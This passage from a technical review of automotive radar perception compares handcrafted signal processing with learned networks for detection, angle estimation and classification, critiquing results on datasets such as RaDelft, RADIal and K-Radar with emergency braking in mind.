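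A sequence of measurements can also contain information that no single measurement has. *Real-Time RCS Extracted Features for Over-ridable Object Classification* (2022) presents a classifier whose handcrafted features come from fitting lines and curves to the RCS values recorded during an approach. It is meant to prevent false braking and to run on a chip with little memory. The interference described earlier, between the direct echo and the echo via the road, is a physical reason to expect this to work. For a radar and a reflector both half a metre above the road, the two echoes alternately reinforce and cancel each other about seven times between 75 and 15 metres. For a can that reflects from a height of six centimetres, the path difference changes by less than one wavelength over the same stretch, so the RCS rises or falls smoothly. The Bosch networks that classify one measurement at a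 time can't use this difference in how the RCS changes.

An object that CFAR misses doesn't appear in the test data, so it doesn't lower the classifier's score. If CFAR and the tracker missed one pedestrian in ten, a classifier with 94% accuracy would correctly classify only 85% of all pedestrians. No study described so far included a network trained on the full chain, so none of them can show whether such a network would have found the missed objects. Apart from the work by Palffy and colleagues on city recordings, all the learned classifiers come from one company, which used its own recordings and has not released them, so others cannot repeat the tests.

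### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments that compare handcrafted and learned features on the same detected objects are scarce, but handcrafted features are still used. In *Grid Search and Genetic Algorithm Optimization of Neural Networks for Automotive Radar*, Ham, Nafornita and colleagues (2025) used them to classify cars, pedestrians and cyclists in city traffic, in a study from the Politehnica University of Timișoara and the car-parts supplier Forvia Hella. A small network with two hidden layers reached 90.0%, and one with nine hidden layers reached about 97.4% using 32 features, including the object's dimensions, its RCS and signal-to-noise ratio, and estimates from the tracker's Kalman filter.

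The features and the network changed at the same time, so the improvement can't be attributed to the features alone. Ham and colleagues also balanced the classes with SMOTE, which creates artificial examples by blending real ones, and their explanation of the accuracy measures implies that the test set contains such examples. If they created them before dividing the data, some test examples are blends of training examples, and the 97.4% figure is too high. The features also rely heavily on motion. Speed separates a pedestrian from a car in moving traffic but doesn't help with a pedestrian standing in the lane or a stopped car, and Ham and colleagues call for features that depend less on movement.

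*Refining Roadside 4D Radar Vehicle Classification Using Point-Cloud Dispersion* (Alsakabi, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) tests a single handcrafted feature. The researchers mounted a Continental 4D radar beside a junction. Its built-in classifier labelled 49.0% of the objects as cars and 48.6% as motorcycles, while 86% of the objects that a nearby camera recorded were cars. The camera recorded objects only up to 13 metres away and the radar to more than 135 metres, but so many motorcycles would be implausible on any part of the road. The researchers then computed how widely an object's reflections were scattered, averaged this over time and set a threshold between the two classes. This reduced the error from 52.1% to 42.7%, which is still not much better than random guessing. A radar beside the road also has a different view from one behind a bumper, and the study included no network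 with learned features.

*Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (Alsharif, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Eindhoven University of Technology and the chipmaker NXP, compared point clouds with spectra for finding objects in a whole scene, which is harder than classifying objects already detected. The researchers varied the CFAR threshold to control how much of the spectrum reached the point cloud. With enough points, a network for point clouds matched the performance of one that received the full range-Doppler spectrum.

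The researchers then added information that the usual processing chain discards. They turned the eight cells around each detected peak into extra points, and gave every point the echo strength in 32 directions instead of only the strongest direction. The point clouds then gave better results than the full spectrum. They also gave better results than a thinned-out spectrum containing the same selected cells, once the selection included at least 3.6% of all cells. In the 2023 RefHist study, the classifier also improved when it received the reflections together with the part of the spectrum around them. In both studies, signal processing selected the regions, and the improvement came from giving the classifier more of the radar's measurements from those regions.

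## Experiments that replace one processing step with a network

Researchers can test the earlier steps as they tested classification, by replacing one calculated step with a network, leaving the rest of the chain unchanged and measuring the effect. This isolates a cause better than comparing whole systems, which usually differ in input, network size and training at once.

STAR, a system by Song and colleagues, replaces both the step that selects reflections and the network that finds objects. It scored 74.3 in average precision (AP) on K-Radar, a public dataset of about 35,000 frames from a 4D radar. AP runs from 0 to 100 and accounts for both missed objects and false alarms. The best earlier system, RADE-Net, scored 68.7. When the researchers replaced their own object detector with a standard network, STAR's score fell to 67.8, slightly below RADE-Net. The comparison of whole systems is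 therefore weak evidence about the selection step, which the researchers tested separately.

When a network replaces one processing step, experimenters must retrain the later steps on its output, or those steps will handle it badly regardless of its quality. A learned detector can also find more targets simply because it lets more returns through, so comparisons between detectors should use the same false-alarm rate.

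### A detector that learns from lidar

Training a network to replace CFAR requires examples of which cells contain objects, and people can't easily label these in a radar tensor. In *A Deep Automotive Radar Detector using the RaDelft Dataset* (2024), Roldan, Palffy and colleagues used lidar (laser scanning) to label them instead. They recorded RaDelft, a public dataset of 16,975 frames in seven scenes, by driving through the Dutch city of Delft with a lidar and a 4D radar. The radar has 86 virtual antennas in a row, which give it an azimuth resolution of 1.33 degrees.

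For each radar frame, a program takes the lidar points recorded closest in time, crops them to the radar's field of view and a range of 50 metres, and deletes those on the road surface, which radar hardly detects. It then marks every cell of the radar's grid that contains at least one lidar point, about 1% of cells. The network learns to predict these marks from the radar tensors of three successive frames. Once trained, it needs no lidar. Its first layers condense the 128 velocity cells at each range and azimuth into 64 numbers. A standard image network then predicts which heights are occupied, and a final part compares the three frames to remove points that flicker.

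Roldan and colleagues trained the network on five scenes, tested it on the other two and compared it with ordered-statistic CFAR. The detection rate is the share of lidar-marked cells that a detector also marks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the remaining cells that it marks. The Chamfer distance, which is used to compare whole point clouds, is the average distance from each lidar point to the nearest radar point plus the average distance from each radar point to the nearest lidar point.

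| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Chamfer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 62.1% | 2.77% | 1.54 m |
| CFAR | 0.41% | 0.015% | 6.73 m |
| Network, without elevation | 74.8% | 1.12% | 2.92 m |
| CFAR, without elevation | 11.6% | 3.1% | 4.11 m |

The first two rows exaggerate the difference. The grid has 5.28 million cells. If 1% of them are occupied, the network marks about 33,000 cells correctly and 145,000 wrongly in each frame, while CFAR marks about 220 correctly and 780 wrongly. Roughly four out of five marks are wrong in both cases, but the network makes almost 180 times as many marks.

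The errors of both the network and CFAR are less serious than they look. The network tends to draw real objects slightly too large, which produces false cells next to them. CFAR's score is lowered by small errors in the alignment of the two sensors. A range cell is only about 10 centimetres deep, so a shift of one cell turns a correct detection into a miss and a false alarm. Unlike CFAR, the network can learn such a shift during training. Roldan and colleagues point out both problems and therefore prefer the Chamfer distance.

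The comparison without elevation is fairer, partly because this radar measures elevation poorly. In that comparison, the network has a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate, so a looser threshold can't explain its advantage. An earlier version of the work, *See Further Than CFAR* (Roldan, Palffy and colleagues, 2024), tested many CFAR settings and reported the five best. None detected more than 1.7% of the marked cells in three dimensions, but their false-alarm rates were at most 0.09%, compared with 2% for the network. Plotting detection rate against false-alarm rate would show how much of this gap comes from the threshold.

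Changes to the network give cleaner evidence, because the training and the reference stay the same. Removing velocity data lowered the detection rate from 62.1% to 50.4%. Lidar doesn't measure velocity, so velocity data must improve detection by helping to locate objects, because stationary objects at different angles approach a moving car at different speeds. Keeping only the strongest 10% of cells as input lowered the detection rate to 57.9%, so selecting cells by strength loses useful data even when a network does the rest of the processing.

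The gain holds on real recordings, though the test scenes come from the same city as the training scenes. The network requires a lot of computation, with 13.2 million parameters and three input frames that hold 92 million values. It also needs angles for every cell, not just those that CFAR selects.

Lidar has its own limits as a reference for emergency braking. The program that deletes the road surface would probably also delete a 25-millimetre-thick steel plate, so the network would learn to ignore the plate, which happens to be the right response. The range limit is a bigger problem, because a detector that works up to 50 metres leaves only 15 metres, or about seven frames at RaDelft's ten frames per second, before a car at 80 km/h has to decide whether to brake for a stopped vehicle.

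Other groups have kept lidar as the reference. *The Impact of 2D Segmentation Backbones on Point Cloud Predictions* (2025) replaces the image network inside the detector with others. *RaUF* (2026) also trains on RaDelft, together with indoor and outdoor recordings from smaller radars. Its network estimates how uncertain each point's position is, which a braking system could use to give less weight to uncertain points.

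### Do better points lead to better classes?

Hu, Alsakabi and colleagues (2025) report in *Reproducing and Extending RaDelft 4D Radar with Camera-Assisted Labels* that 92% of the occupied cells in RaDelft belong to scenery such as buildings and trees. A network could therefore reach a high detection rate while missing every pedestrian, which would make it of little use to a classifier.

Hu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University rebuilt a network from the Delft group that predicts whether a cell is occupied and by what. The original code was not public, so they worked from the description and the published data. The table compares the original results with theirs.

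| | Original | Rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| All occupied cells detected | 63.1% | 65.1% |
| Vehicle cells detected | 34.8% | 42.3% |
| Pedestrian and cyclist cells detected | 23.1% | 28.9% |
| Chamfer distance, all points | 2.15 m | 1.72 m |
| Chamfer distance, road users only | 6.73 m | 6.53 m |

The network detected the scenery fairly well, but its points for road users were on average several times as far from the lidar points as its points for scenery. It wrongly labelled only 0.04% of cells as pedestrians or cyclists, but in a grid of about four million cells that is some 1,600 per frame. Later steps could group or discard many of these errors, but a braking system would need very few to remain.

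The results also depend heavily on the class weights used in training. Hu and colleagues gave a pedestrian cell about 47,000 times the weight of an empty one, because otherwise the network learns to label almost everything empty. Small changes to these weights considerably shifted the balance between misses and false alarms, which may explain part of the difference between the two columns. Neither team ran the same classifier on CFAR points, so the RaDelft experiments show that the point cloud is better, but not whether this improves classification.

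In the experiment with different CFAR thresholds described earlier, Alsharif and colleagues directly measured the effect on object detection. On RADIal, a dataset of about two hours of driving, their point-cloud network reached an F1 score of 81.0 when the threshold kept 0.7% of the cells in the range-Doppler spectrum. The score rose to 86 with 1.6% of the cells, 90.2 with 5.7% and 91.5 with 30.8%, where it matched the network that used the full spectrum. Each score is the average of ten training runs.

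A strict threshold therefore lowers performance by about ten points, and most of the loss disappears once CFAR keeps a few per cent of the cells. The easiest way to improve detection may be to lower the threshold rather than use a network. Processing the extra cells adds little time, since the network ran at 264 frames per second at 5.7% density and 207 at 30.8%, against 169 for the network on the full spectrum. These speeds were measured on a data-centre graphics processor, so only their ratios are relevant to a car.

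### STAR: selecting points by their use

STAR scores each cell in a grid of radar power by how much it helps detection, based on the cell and its neighbours. The grid has 0.4-metre cells and covers 72 metres ahead of the car and 12.8 metres across. The network outputs the 8,192 highest-scoring cells, about 6% of the grid, as a point cloud.

Such a selection is difficult to train because a small change in a cell's score usually leaves the list of selected cells, and thus the detection error, unchanged, so the training algorithm has no basis for adjusting the score. During training, Song and colleagues therefore also multiplied the object detectors' internal values by the scores. If a higher score for some cell would reduce the detection error, the algorithm could then raise it, without labels for individual cells. They trained STAR with its own detector and six existing ones at the same time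 so that the selection would not be specific to one design.

To test the points on their own, the researchers saved STAR's output and trained the six existing detectors on it from scratch. The table gives average precision (AP) for three-dimensional boxes, counting a detection as correct if its box overlaps the real one by at least 30%.

| Detector | Cars, original points | Cars, STAR points | Buses and trucks, original points | Buses and trucks, STAR points |
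|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTNH | 47.4 | 62.9 | 34.4 | 34.8 |
| RPFA | 45.2 | 53.8 | 26.7 | 38.4 |
| RadarPillarNet | 55.6 | 55.7 | 41.1 | 41.9 |
| MVFAN | 53.5 | 56.7 | 26.0 | 35.8 |
| SMURF | 48.1 | 55.5 | 34.6 | 36.3 |
| DADAN | 53.1 | 54.5 | 34.1 | 32.9 |

The gain averaged about 4.8 points across all comparable settings, including those with stricter overlap requirements and boxes seen from above. This is the best evidence so far that a learned selection step improves object detection on real roads, not just an intermediate score.

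However, the gains varied widely between detectors. RadarPillarNet, the best detector with the original points, gained almost nothing, and under the stricter requirement of 50% overlap its score for buses and trucks fell from 21.6 to 17.1. RTNH gained the most, but this may be partly due to different training. The table marks the other five detectors' baselines as reproduced by the researchers, but not RTNH's, which equals the figure published with the dataset. Without RTNH, the average gain for cars in the table above falls from 6.0 to 4.1 points.

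STAR was trained with the same six detectors used to test it. The detectors were retrained from scratch for the test, but STAR's point selection had already adapted to their designs. Testing with a seventh detector that was not used in STAR's training would show whether the selected points are useful in general.

According to *Rethinking Radar 3D Perception* (2026), a study from Bosch and the universities of Stuttgart and Freiburg, K-Radar's original points are the cells with the highest power, so the baseline is probably not CFAR either. A threshold that adapts to the local noise, as CFAR's does, might have done better. The study also notes that K-Radar's official split puts parts of the same drive in both the training and test data, which makes the test easier for any learned step.

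For emergency braking, the largest gap is that Song and colleagues tested no pedestrians, cyclists or harmless objects, only cars, buses and trucks. STAR's grid also averages over velocity, so its points carry no micro-Doppler, which helps most in identifying the untested classes.

STAR reduced the computation in the later steps because it produced fewer points than the original clouds, which averaged about 18,200. The six detectors took 5% to 68% less time, and the slowest, SMURF, needed 40 milliseconds instead of 124. But the researchers computed the points beforehand, so these times exclude STAR, which has to process the whole grid in every frame. The full pipeline is faster only if STAR takes less time than it saves in the detectors.

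The complete system's score for boxes seen from above is also sensitive to the number of selected points. It fell from 74.3 with 8,192 points to about 68 with half or twice as many, while the score for three-dimensional boxes hardly changed. The researchers chose 8,192 based on these results, so the headline figure may overstate the system's performance.

### Cleaning the spectrum without labels

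The Bosch study tests a learned step that needs neither lidar nor labelled objects. Its network receives a radar spectrum in which 40% of the cells are hidden and the rest are blurred, and it learns to fill in the hidden cells. An object's echo spreads over neighbouring cells, so the network can predict it from what remains. It cannot learn to predict random noise, which has no such pattern. The researchers then passed complete spectra through the trained network, which returned cleaned versions.

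They then trained the same object detector from scratch on either the original or the cleaned spectra. With the cleaned spectra, average AP over cars, large vehicles and pedestrians rose from 48.9 to 52.0 for boxes seen from above, and from 43.1 to 45.7 in three dimensions. Only the input changed, so the cleaning step must have caused the gain, apart from chance variation between training runs. Cleaning added no information about the scene, so the gain fits the theoretical result that processing can help a classifier with limited training data.

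The same study casts some doubt on using lidar to train radar networks. Starting the detector from a network trained on radar data alone gave an AP of 55.9 for boxes seen from above, compared with 52.2 and 53.1 for two methods that used lidar in this preparatory training. All three beat the detector without preparatory training. One explanation suggested in the study is that imitating lidar teaches a network to discard echoes that lidar can't record but that still help to find objects. Dense spectra take far more computation than point clouds, however.

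### Angle estimation in simulation and in the chamber

The natural way to test a network's angle estimation is to give it the antenna phases of one detected cell and compare its estimate with a formula's. Most such studies in the survey by Fuchs and colleagues used only simulated data, as Bialer and colleagues did.

Fuchs and colleagues went further and compared three networks with classical estimators on the hardest kind of array, a single row of four antennas. By the usual rule, its resolution is about 29 degrees. They trained the networks on one to three reflectors per cell, with echoes 10 to 40 decibels above the noise, and separated simulation from measurement in three tests:

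- In the first, both training and test data came from the ideal signal model.
- The second used the same trained networks, but the test data included the gain and phase errors of real sensors.
- For the third, the researchers trained the networks with the measured errors of 352 sensors and tested them on 62 others.

The measurements come from the anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs stray reflections. The researchers turned each sensor in front of a single metal reflector, then added signals from different angles to create scenes with several reflectors. Several networks could separate reflectors that were closer together than the array's resolution. The experiment represents the differences between sensors realistically, but it leaves out the main problem on the road because the chamber has no road surface, guard rail or bumper.

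A network of this design can be less accurate than the formula when there is one strong reflector. The three networks choose among 120 angles about one degree apart, so rounding causes a typical error of 0.29 degrees. The Cramér-Rao bound for four antennas is 0.58 degrees at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels and 0.18 degrees at 30. Above about 26 decibels, rounding therefore limits accuracy more than noise does, unless a later step interpolates between the angles.

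The amount of computation depends on the network's design. The smallest of the three networks has 13,657 parameters and the largest about 12.5 million. An exhaustive search over the same 120 angles would have to try 7,140 combinations for two reflectors and 280,840 for three. The smallest network would need far less computation than the search for three reflectors, but only modestly less for two.

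### Angle estimation on the road

RADIal offers a rougher comparison on real roads. Some networks have to learn the angles from the antenna spectra, while others receive points with calculated angles. Alsharif and colleagues list the average angle error for both kinds:

| Network | Angles | Parameters | Angle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFT-RadNet | Learned | 3.8 million | 0.17° |
| T-FFTRadNet | Learned | 9.6 million | 0.12° |
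| SparseRadNet | Learned | 6.9 million | 0.10° |
| PointPillars | Calculated | 2.4 million | 0.21° |
| PointTransformerV3 | Calculated | 46.4 million | 0.12° |

The difference between the best and the worst is about 10 centimetres at 50 metres, which hardly matters for deciding whether an object is in the lane. Network size seems to matter as much as the source of the angles, since the two networks with calculated angles differ by almost a factor of two. The errors cover only the objects that each network found, so a network that misses difficult objects may look more precise.

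In the test with identical selected cells, the enriched point clouds described earlier scored on average 1.3 points higher in F1 than the thinned-out spectra, from which FFT-RadNet had to learn the angles. The researchers acknowledge that better network designs might close this gap. On these recordings, replacing the angle formula with a network brought no clear benefit. However, RADIal's radar has many antennas, and there is more reason to learn the angles when the array is small and one cell contains several reflectors.

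### Interference from other radars

A network that removes interference has to outperform the formula described earlier, which cuts out the disturbed samples and works worst on long bursts. Suppose a long burst spoils 50 of the 512 samples in the example radar's chirp, at the same place in every chirp, and the processor sets them to zero. After the Fourier transform, every strong echo has ripples around it that are only about 19 decibels weaker than its peak and extend almost two metres to either side. A pedestrian's radar cross-section is 17 to 18 decibels below that of a large vehicle, so the echo of a pedestrian beside a lorry would barely stand out from the ripples.

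A network that estimates the missing samples well could keep a faint echo visible. *Rad-R* (Mallick, Yim and colleagues, 2026) names RIMformer and RIME-Net as two networks for removing interference. But a network that improves the average signal may also erase a faint echo along with the interference. The ratio of signal to interference would barely change, yet a braking system could miss a child as a result.

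The test that matters for braking would follow the design Song and colleagues used for STAR. Researchers would record the same scene with a second radar switched on and off, clean the disturbed recording once with a formula and once with a network, and train the same classifier on each result. The undisturbed recording would show how much there was to recover. Mallick and colleagues plan to add interference to their dataset of raw samples, which so far covers four hardware faults, including vibration and blocked antennas.

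## Benchmarks of networks that find objects in unthresholded radar data

Researchers compare full-chain networks mainly on two public datasets, RADIal and K-Radar, and these comparisons come closest to a direct test of the approach. RADIal includes raw samples, so researchers can use it to test whether a network gains anything by starting before the Fourier transforms. K-Radar has only calculated tensors, but it covers fog, rain and snow and labels pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles.

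### RADIal labels only vehicles

Rebut and colleagues recorded RADIal with a radar that has 12 transmitters and 16 receivers, which make 192 virtual antennas. The 91 recordings last one to four minutes each and come from cities, country roads and motorways. Of about 25,000 frames, 8,252 have labels. These mark about 9,550 vehicles, little more than one per labelled frame.

As Yang, Khatri and colleagues (2023) note in *ADCNet*, RADIal's detection labels cover only vehicles. Pedestrians, cyclists, cans and steel plates count as background. A network could reach a perfect detection score on RADIal without detecting a single pedestrian, so the dataset cannot test whether a network can tell pedestrians from harmless objects, as emergency braking requires.

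Networks for camera images and lidar proposed the labels, and people then checked them. *Deep learning for radar data exploitation of autonomous vehicle* (2022), a thesis by one of the dataset's makers, calls this a "semi-automatic pipeline". A vehicle that both camera and lidar missed probably has no label, so a radar network's correct detection of it would count as a false alarm.

### How FFT-RadNet learns angles

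All 12 transmitters of RADIal's radar send at the same time. Each one shifts the phase of its signal by its own fixed amount from chirp to chirp, so that the signals can be separated. After the Fourier transforms, this shift looks like an extra velocity, so every object appears 12 times along the velocity axis of each receiver's spectrum, at known spacings. A formula would calculate the object's angle from the phases of these copies, 192 in total across the 16 receivers.

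Rebut and colleagues' network, FFT-RadNet, has to learn this calculation from the labels. It works in four steps:

1. The first layer reads 12 velocity cells at a time, spaced exactly as far apart as the copies, which brings the contributions of all transmitters together. A second layer combines the receivers and compresses the result.
2. An image-style encoder shrinks the range and velocity axes by a factor of 16, while the number of channels (the values the network holds for each cell) grows. The channels come to encode azimuth.
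3. A decoder swaps the velocity axis with the channels, which turns the data into a map of range by azimuth, and restores detail along the range axis.
4. For each cell of 0.8 metres by 0.8 degrees, the last layers estimate the probability that it contains a vehicle and correct the position within the cell. A separate branch marks the space that is free to drive in.

The engineers chose the spacing in the first step using their knowledge of the transmitters, so FFT-RadNet's design includes some signal processing, although it contains no angle formula.

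### Networks that start from raw samples

T-FFTRadNet does the same task with a transformer, a type of network that weighs the parts of its input against each other. It was tested in two versions, one that takes spectra and one that takes raw samples and so must also learn a replacement for the Fourier transforms.

Yang and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving company Motional, gave their network ADCNet more help. Its first layers are matrix multiplications initialized with the weights of the Fourier transform plus random noise. Without the noise, training may fail to improve on these weights.

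They then taught the network to imitate conventional processing, which is called distillation. The software that comes with RADIal calculated a full tensor of range, azimuth and velocity for each frame, using a formula for the angles that is too slow to use in a car. The network learned to predict a reduced version of this tensor, with about 8 million cells, from the raw samples. This requires no human labels, so Yang and colleagues could also use the two thirds of RADIal's frames that have none. They excluded the test set's recordings from this stage, then trained the network on the vehicle labels.

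RAVEN, from Georgia Tech, processes the chirps one after another. A small network for each receiver reduces the 512 samples of a chirp to two numbers. An attention layer then compares the 16 receivers and, with one learned query for each of the 12 transmitters, builds features for all 192 virtual antennas. A third network processes these features chirp by chirp and updates a compact memory, from which the last layers predict vehicles and free space.

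The order of these steps affects both accuracy and computation. In tests by RAVEN's developers, the final design reached an F1 score of 93 out of 100, while a version that processed all receivers together from the start scored 77. A version that compared the antennas first, at full resolution, scored 88 and needed 34 times as much computation as the final design.

RAVEN can also stop processing a frame early, once new chirps add little to its memory. *RAVEN* reports that scores hardly improved after about 64 of the 256 chirps. But using a quarter of the chirps makes velocity resolution four times as coarse, which blurs the micro-Doppler that helps distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. Scores on RADIal cannot reflect this loss because the dataset contains no labelled pedestrians.

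### The scores on RADIal

RADIal's scoring averages precision (the share of reported vehicles that are real) and recall (the share of real vehicles that the network finds) over a range of confidence thresholds. The scores in the first six rows below come from Yang and colleagues. The other scores, and most of the figures on size and computation, come from *RAVEN*. Computation is measured in billions of multiply-add operations per frame.

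| Network | Input | Parameters (millions) | Computation | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixor | Point cloud | – | – | 96 | 32 | 48 |
| Pixor | Range-azimuth map | – | – | 97 | 82 | 89 |
| FFT-RadNet | Spectrum | 3.8 | 147 | 97 | 82 | 89 |
| T-FFTRadNet | Spectrum | 9.6 | – | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| T-FFTRadNet | Raw samples | 9.6 | 97 | 88 | 87 | 87 |
| ADCNet | Raw samples | 2.5 | – | 95 | 89 | 92 |
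| SparseRadNet | Selected parts of the spectrum | 6.9 | 130 | 96 | 91 | 93 |
| RAVEN | Raw samples | 1.5 | 1.0 | 95 | 92 | 93 |
| RAVEN, stopping early | Raw samples | 1.5 | 0.27 | 88 | 89 | 89 |

The poor result for point clouds in the first row is largely due to a weak baseline network, which missed two thirds of the vehicles. Alsharif and colleagues, whose experiment with CFAR thresholds was described earlier, later reached F1 scores of 81 to 91.5 with point clouds on the same dataset, depending on how many cells the threshold let through. Oddly, the baseline also scored higher on the hard part of the test set (55) than on the easy part (45), while every other network with scores for both parts did worse on the hard one.

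The second and third rows are a better test of learned angles. Pixor, a network designed for point clouds, reached the same F1 score as FFT-RadNet when given a map with calculated angles. On the hard part of the test set, Pixor scored 81 and FFT-RadNet 76. So FFT-RadNet's advantage is that it avoids calculating angles for every cell, which takes a lot of computation for a radar with 192 virtual antennas.

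The best networks' scores are too close to rank them. A fifth of RADIal's labels would be about 1,900 vehicles from at most 18 recordings. If every vehicle were an independent test, a recall of 90% would have a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The real error would be larger because neighbouring frames often show the same vehicle. TransRadar, another network that uses Fourier-transformed data, also matches RAVEN's F1 score of 93.

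### Do raw samples beat the spectrum?

In theory, raw samples contain no more information than their Fourier transform, since the transform is reversible. The fairest evidence comes from networks that researchers tested with both inputs. In each pair below, the version for raw samples starts with a learned transform and is otherwise the same.

| Network | F1 from the spectrum | F1 from raw samples |
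|---|---|---|
| T-FFTRadNet | 90 | 87 |
| FFT-RadNet | 88 | 88 |
| FFT-RadNet with a different image network (U-Net) | 80 | 86 |

Networks given raw samples did worse in one comparison, about the same in another and better in a third, which had the weakest design. The FFT-RadNet result also hides a trade-off, since the learned transform raised recall from 82 to 89 but lowered precision from 97 to 87. For a braking system, that means fewer missed objects but more false alarms, and a lower confidence threshold might have had much the same effect.

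Skipping the Fourier transforms also saves little computation. For RADIal's frames of 256 chirps, 512 samples and 16 receivers, the fast Fourier transforms for range and velocity take about 18 million complex multiplications, or 70 million real ones. That is 7% of what RAVEN needs and 0.05% of what FFT-RadNet needs. RAVEN needs little computation because it condenses each receiver's chirps before it compares antennas, reducing 4.2 million numbers per frame to 8,192. A network that starts from spectra could try a similar reduction.

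Such strong compression may suit RADIal, where a typical frame has one labelled vehicle, but the dataset can't be used to test whether 8,192 numbers can also preserve the faint echo of a child between parked cars. Fewer operations also don't translate directly into speed. On a laptop graphics processor, RAVEN processed a whole frame in 20 milliseconds. This was faster than FFT-RadNet, which took 54, but slightly slower than ADCNet, which took 18, because RAVEN's first stage has to process long sequences.

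RAVEN's developers also tested it on RaDICaL, a dataset recorded with a smaller radar, where the task is to mark occupied areas. All nine networks they compared scored between 98.6 and 99.7 out of 100, so the task was too easy to show meaningful differences between them.

### What pretraining contributes

ADCNet's five-point lead in F1 score over T-FFTRadNet probably comes more from its pre-training than from its input, since both networks start from raw samples. *RAVEN* lists a simpler network for raw samples twice, with an F1 score of 85 in one entry and 80 in the other, which is marked "NPT". If "NPT" means "no pre-training", as seems likely, training that network to imitate the calculated tensors also raised its score by five points.

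ADCNet doesn't need calculated angles in the car, but in this training it learned to find angles from targets calculated with a formula, so its success is weak evidence against signal processing. It also trained on up to 16,700 frames without vehicle labels. FFT-RadNet could have learned from the same frames by predicting the same tensors from its spectra, but Yang and colleagues copied its scores from the original publication, where it had no such training. In their table, ADCNet and FFT-RadNet therefore differ in both input and amount of training data.

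The formula used as the teacher was also simple. Yang and colleagues wanted to try more accurate methods such as MUSIC but lacked the antenna positions and other details of the radar. A better teacher might produce a better network, although a network trained only to imitate its teacher would also reproduce its errors, such as those from road reflections. Later training on vehicle labels can correct some of these errors.

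### Learning angles without a calibrated formula

RADIal's radar has far more antennas than most car radars. *On Learning Spatial Structure from Pre-Beamforming Per-Antenna Range-Doppler Radar Measurements* (2026), by Sebastian, Berthold and colleagues at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, uses a commercial sensor with 48 virtual antennas. Their network receives each antenna's range-Doppler spectrum and predicts which half-metre squares of ground ahead contain something, with lidar as the reference. They recorded 16,600 frames on a campus and on test tracks, and kept training and validation recordings separate.

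The network reached an AP of 36, scored square by square. A guess from the overall share of occupied squares scored 5, and a map that used only the strength of the echoes at each distance scored 6. The researchers then altered the input and retrained the network each time:

| Input | AP |
|---|---|
| Complete spectra | 36 |
| Phase only | 33 |
| Strength only | 17 |
| Phases shuffled between antennas | 19 |
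| Half of the receivers | 24 |
| A quarter of the receivers | 15 |
| Averaged over velocity | 29 |

The network evidently learned to use the phase differences between antennas. Shifting all phases by the same amount had no effect, as expected, because it leaves those differences unchanged.

Sebastian and colleagues could not make the most important comparison, between their network and a conventional angle formula, because the formula needs calibration data that the sensor's manufacturer keeps secret. Their result shows that a network can recover angles from an ordinary radar without this data, but a calibrated formula might score higher or lower than the network's 36. The network also merged small objects that stood close together, and its AP fell from 44 within 20 metres to 25 beyond 40 metres. A car travelling at 80 km/h has to decide how to respond 35 metres before it reaches a stopped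 vehicle.

### K-Radar and the strongest tenth of the cells

*K-Radar* (2022), by Paek, Kong and Wijaya, introduced a dataset of the same name with 35,000 radar frames, recorded together with lidar and camera data, and 93,300 labelled objects in five classes. Each radar frame is a tensor with 256 steps in range, 107 in azimuth, 64 in velocity and 37 in elevation, or 65 million cells, and takes up 260 megabytes. The dataset cannot be used to test networks that take raw samples as input, because its tensors are already the output of Fourier transforms.

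RTNH, K-Radar's baseline network, receives only the 10% of cells with the highest power. This is also a threshold, though much looser than CFAR normally applies, and strong echoes from a guard rail can displace a weak one from a pedestrian. Paek and colleagues found that height information improved detection considerably. In *Enhanced K-Radar* (2023), they tested how sparse the data can become by preparing versions that keep between 0.01% and 10% of the cells.

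RTNH's successor, RTNH+, raises the AP for cars from 47.4 to 57.6 with two-stage selection using CFAR and a new height encoding. Part of the gain may come from the return to CFAR, but the two changes were introduced together, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

*RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner et al., 2026) reduces the radar tensor by taking maxima instead of selecting cells. For each combination of range, azimuth and velocity, it keeps the strongest value over all elevations, and for each combination of range, azimuth and elevation, it keeps the strongest value over all velocities. Together, the two results take up 21 megabytes instead of 260. A weak cell is kept if no stronger cell lies on the same line along elevation or velocity, but the reduction loses the link between an echo's height and its velocity.

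RADE-Net processes these data like an image and reaches an AP of 64.1 for cars. Its simplest version scored 58.0, so about six points came from additions such as attention modules, which a network for point clouds could also use. Calculating the maxima currently takes 1.1 seconds per frame, during which a car at 80 km/h travels about 25 metres. The researchers have not yet optimised that step, and taking a maximum is a simple operation for a dedicated chip.

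Velocity is of limited use in K-Radar because its radar measures only velocities between about −1.9 and 1.9 metres per second, as Fang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *RaMOD*. The measured velocity of an object approaching at 50 km/h wraps around this range almost four times, and many leg and wheel movements also wrap around. K-Radar is therefore poorly suited to testing how much a full tensor's micro-Doppler would help a classifier.

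### Results by weather

The table gives the AP for cars, again with a required overlap of 30% between three-dimensional boxes. RADE-Net and RTNH use only radar, and Voxel-RCNN uses only lidar. DinoRADE, a later network from the RADE-Net team, uses radar and a camera.

| Weather | RTNH | RADE-Net | DinoRADE | Voxel-RCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 49.9 | 60.7 | 72.8 | 81.8 |
| Overcast | 56.7 | 72.0 | 84.9 | 69.6 |
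| Fog | 52.8 | 85.4 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| Rain | 42.0 | 55.4 | 68.4 | 47.1 |
| Sleet | 41.5 | 63.6 | 58.4 | 46.9 |
| Light snow | 50.6 | 68.6 | 70.4 | 54.8 |
| Heavy snow | 44.5 | 67.6 | 65.0 | 37.2 |
| All | 47.4 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 46.4 |

RADE-Net does 25 points better in fog than in normal weather, although fog cannot improve a radar's view. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which differ between kinds of weather in the number of objects and their distances. Changes in one network's score from one kind of weather to another therefore reflect the scenes more than the weather, so it is safer to compare different networks in the same weather. The lidar network beats RADE-Net by 21 points in normal weather but trails it by 30 in heavy snow.

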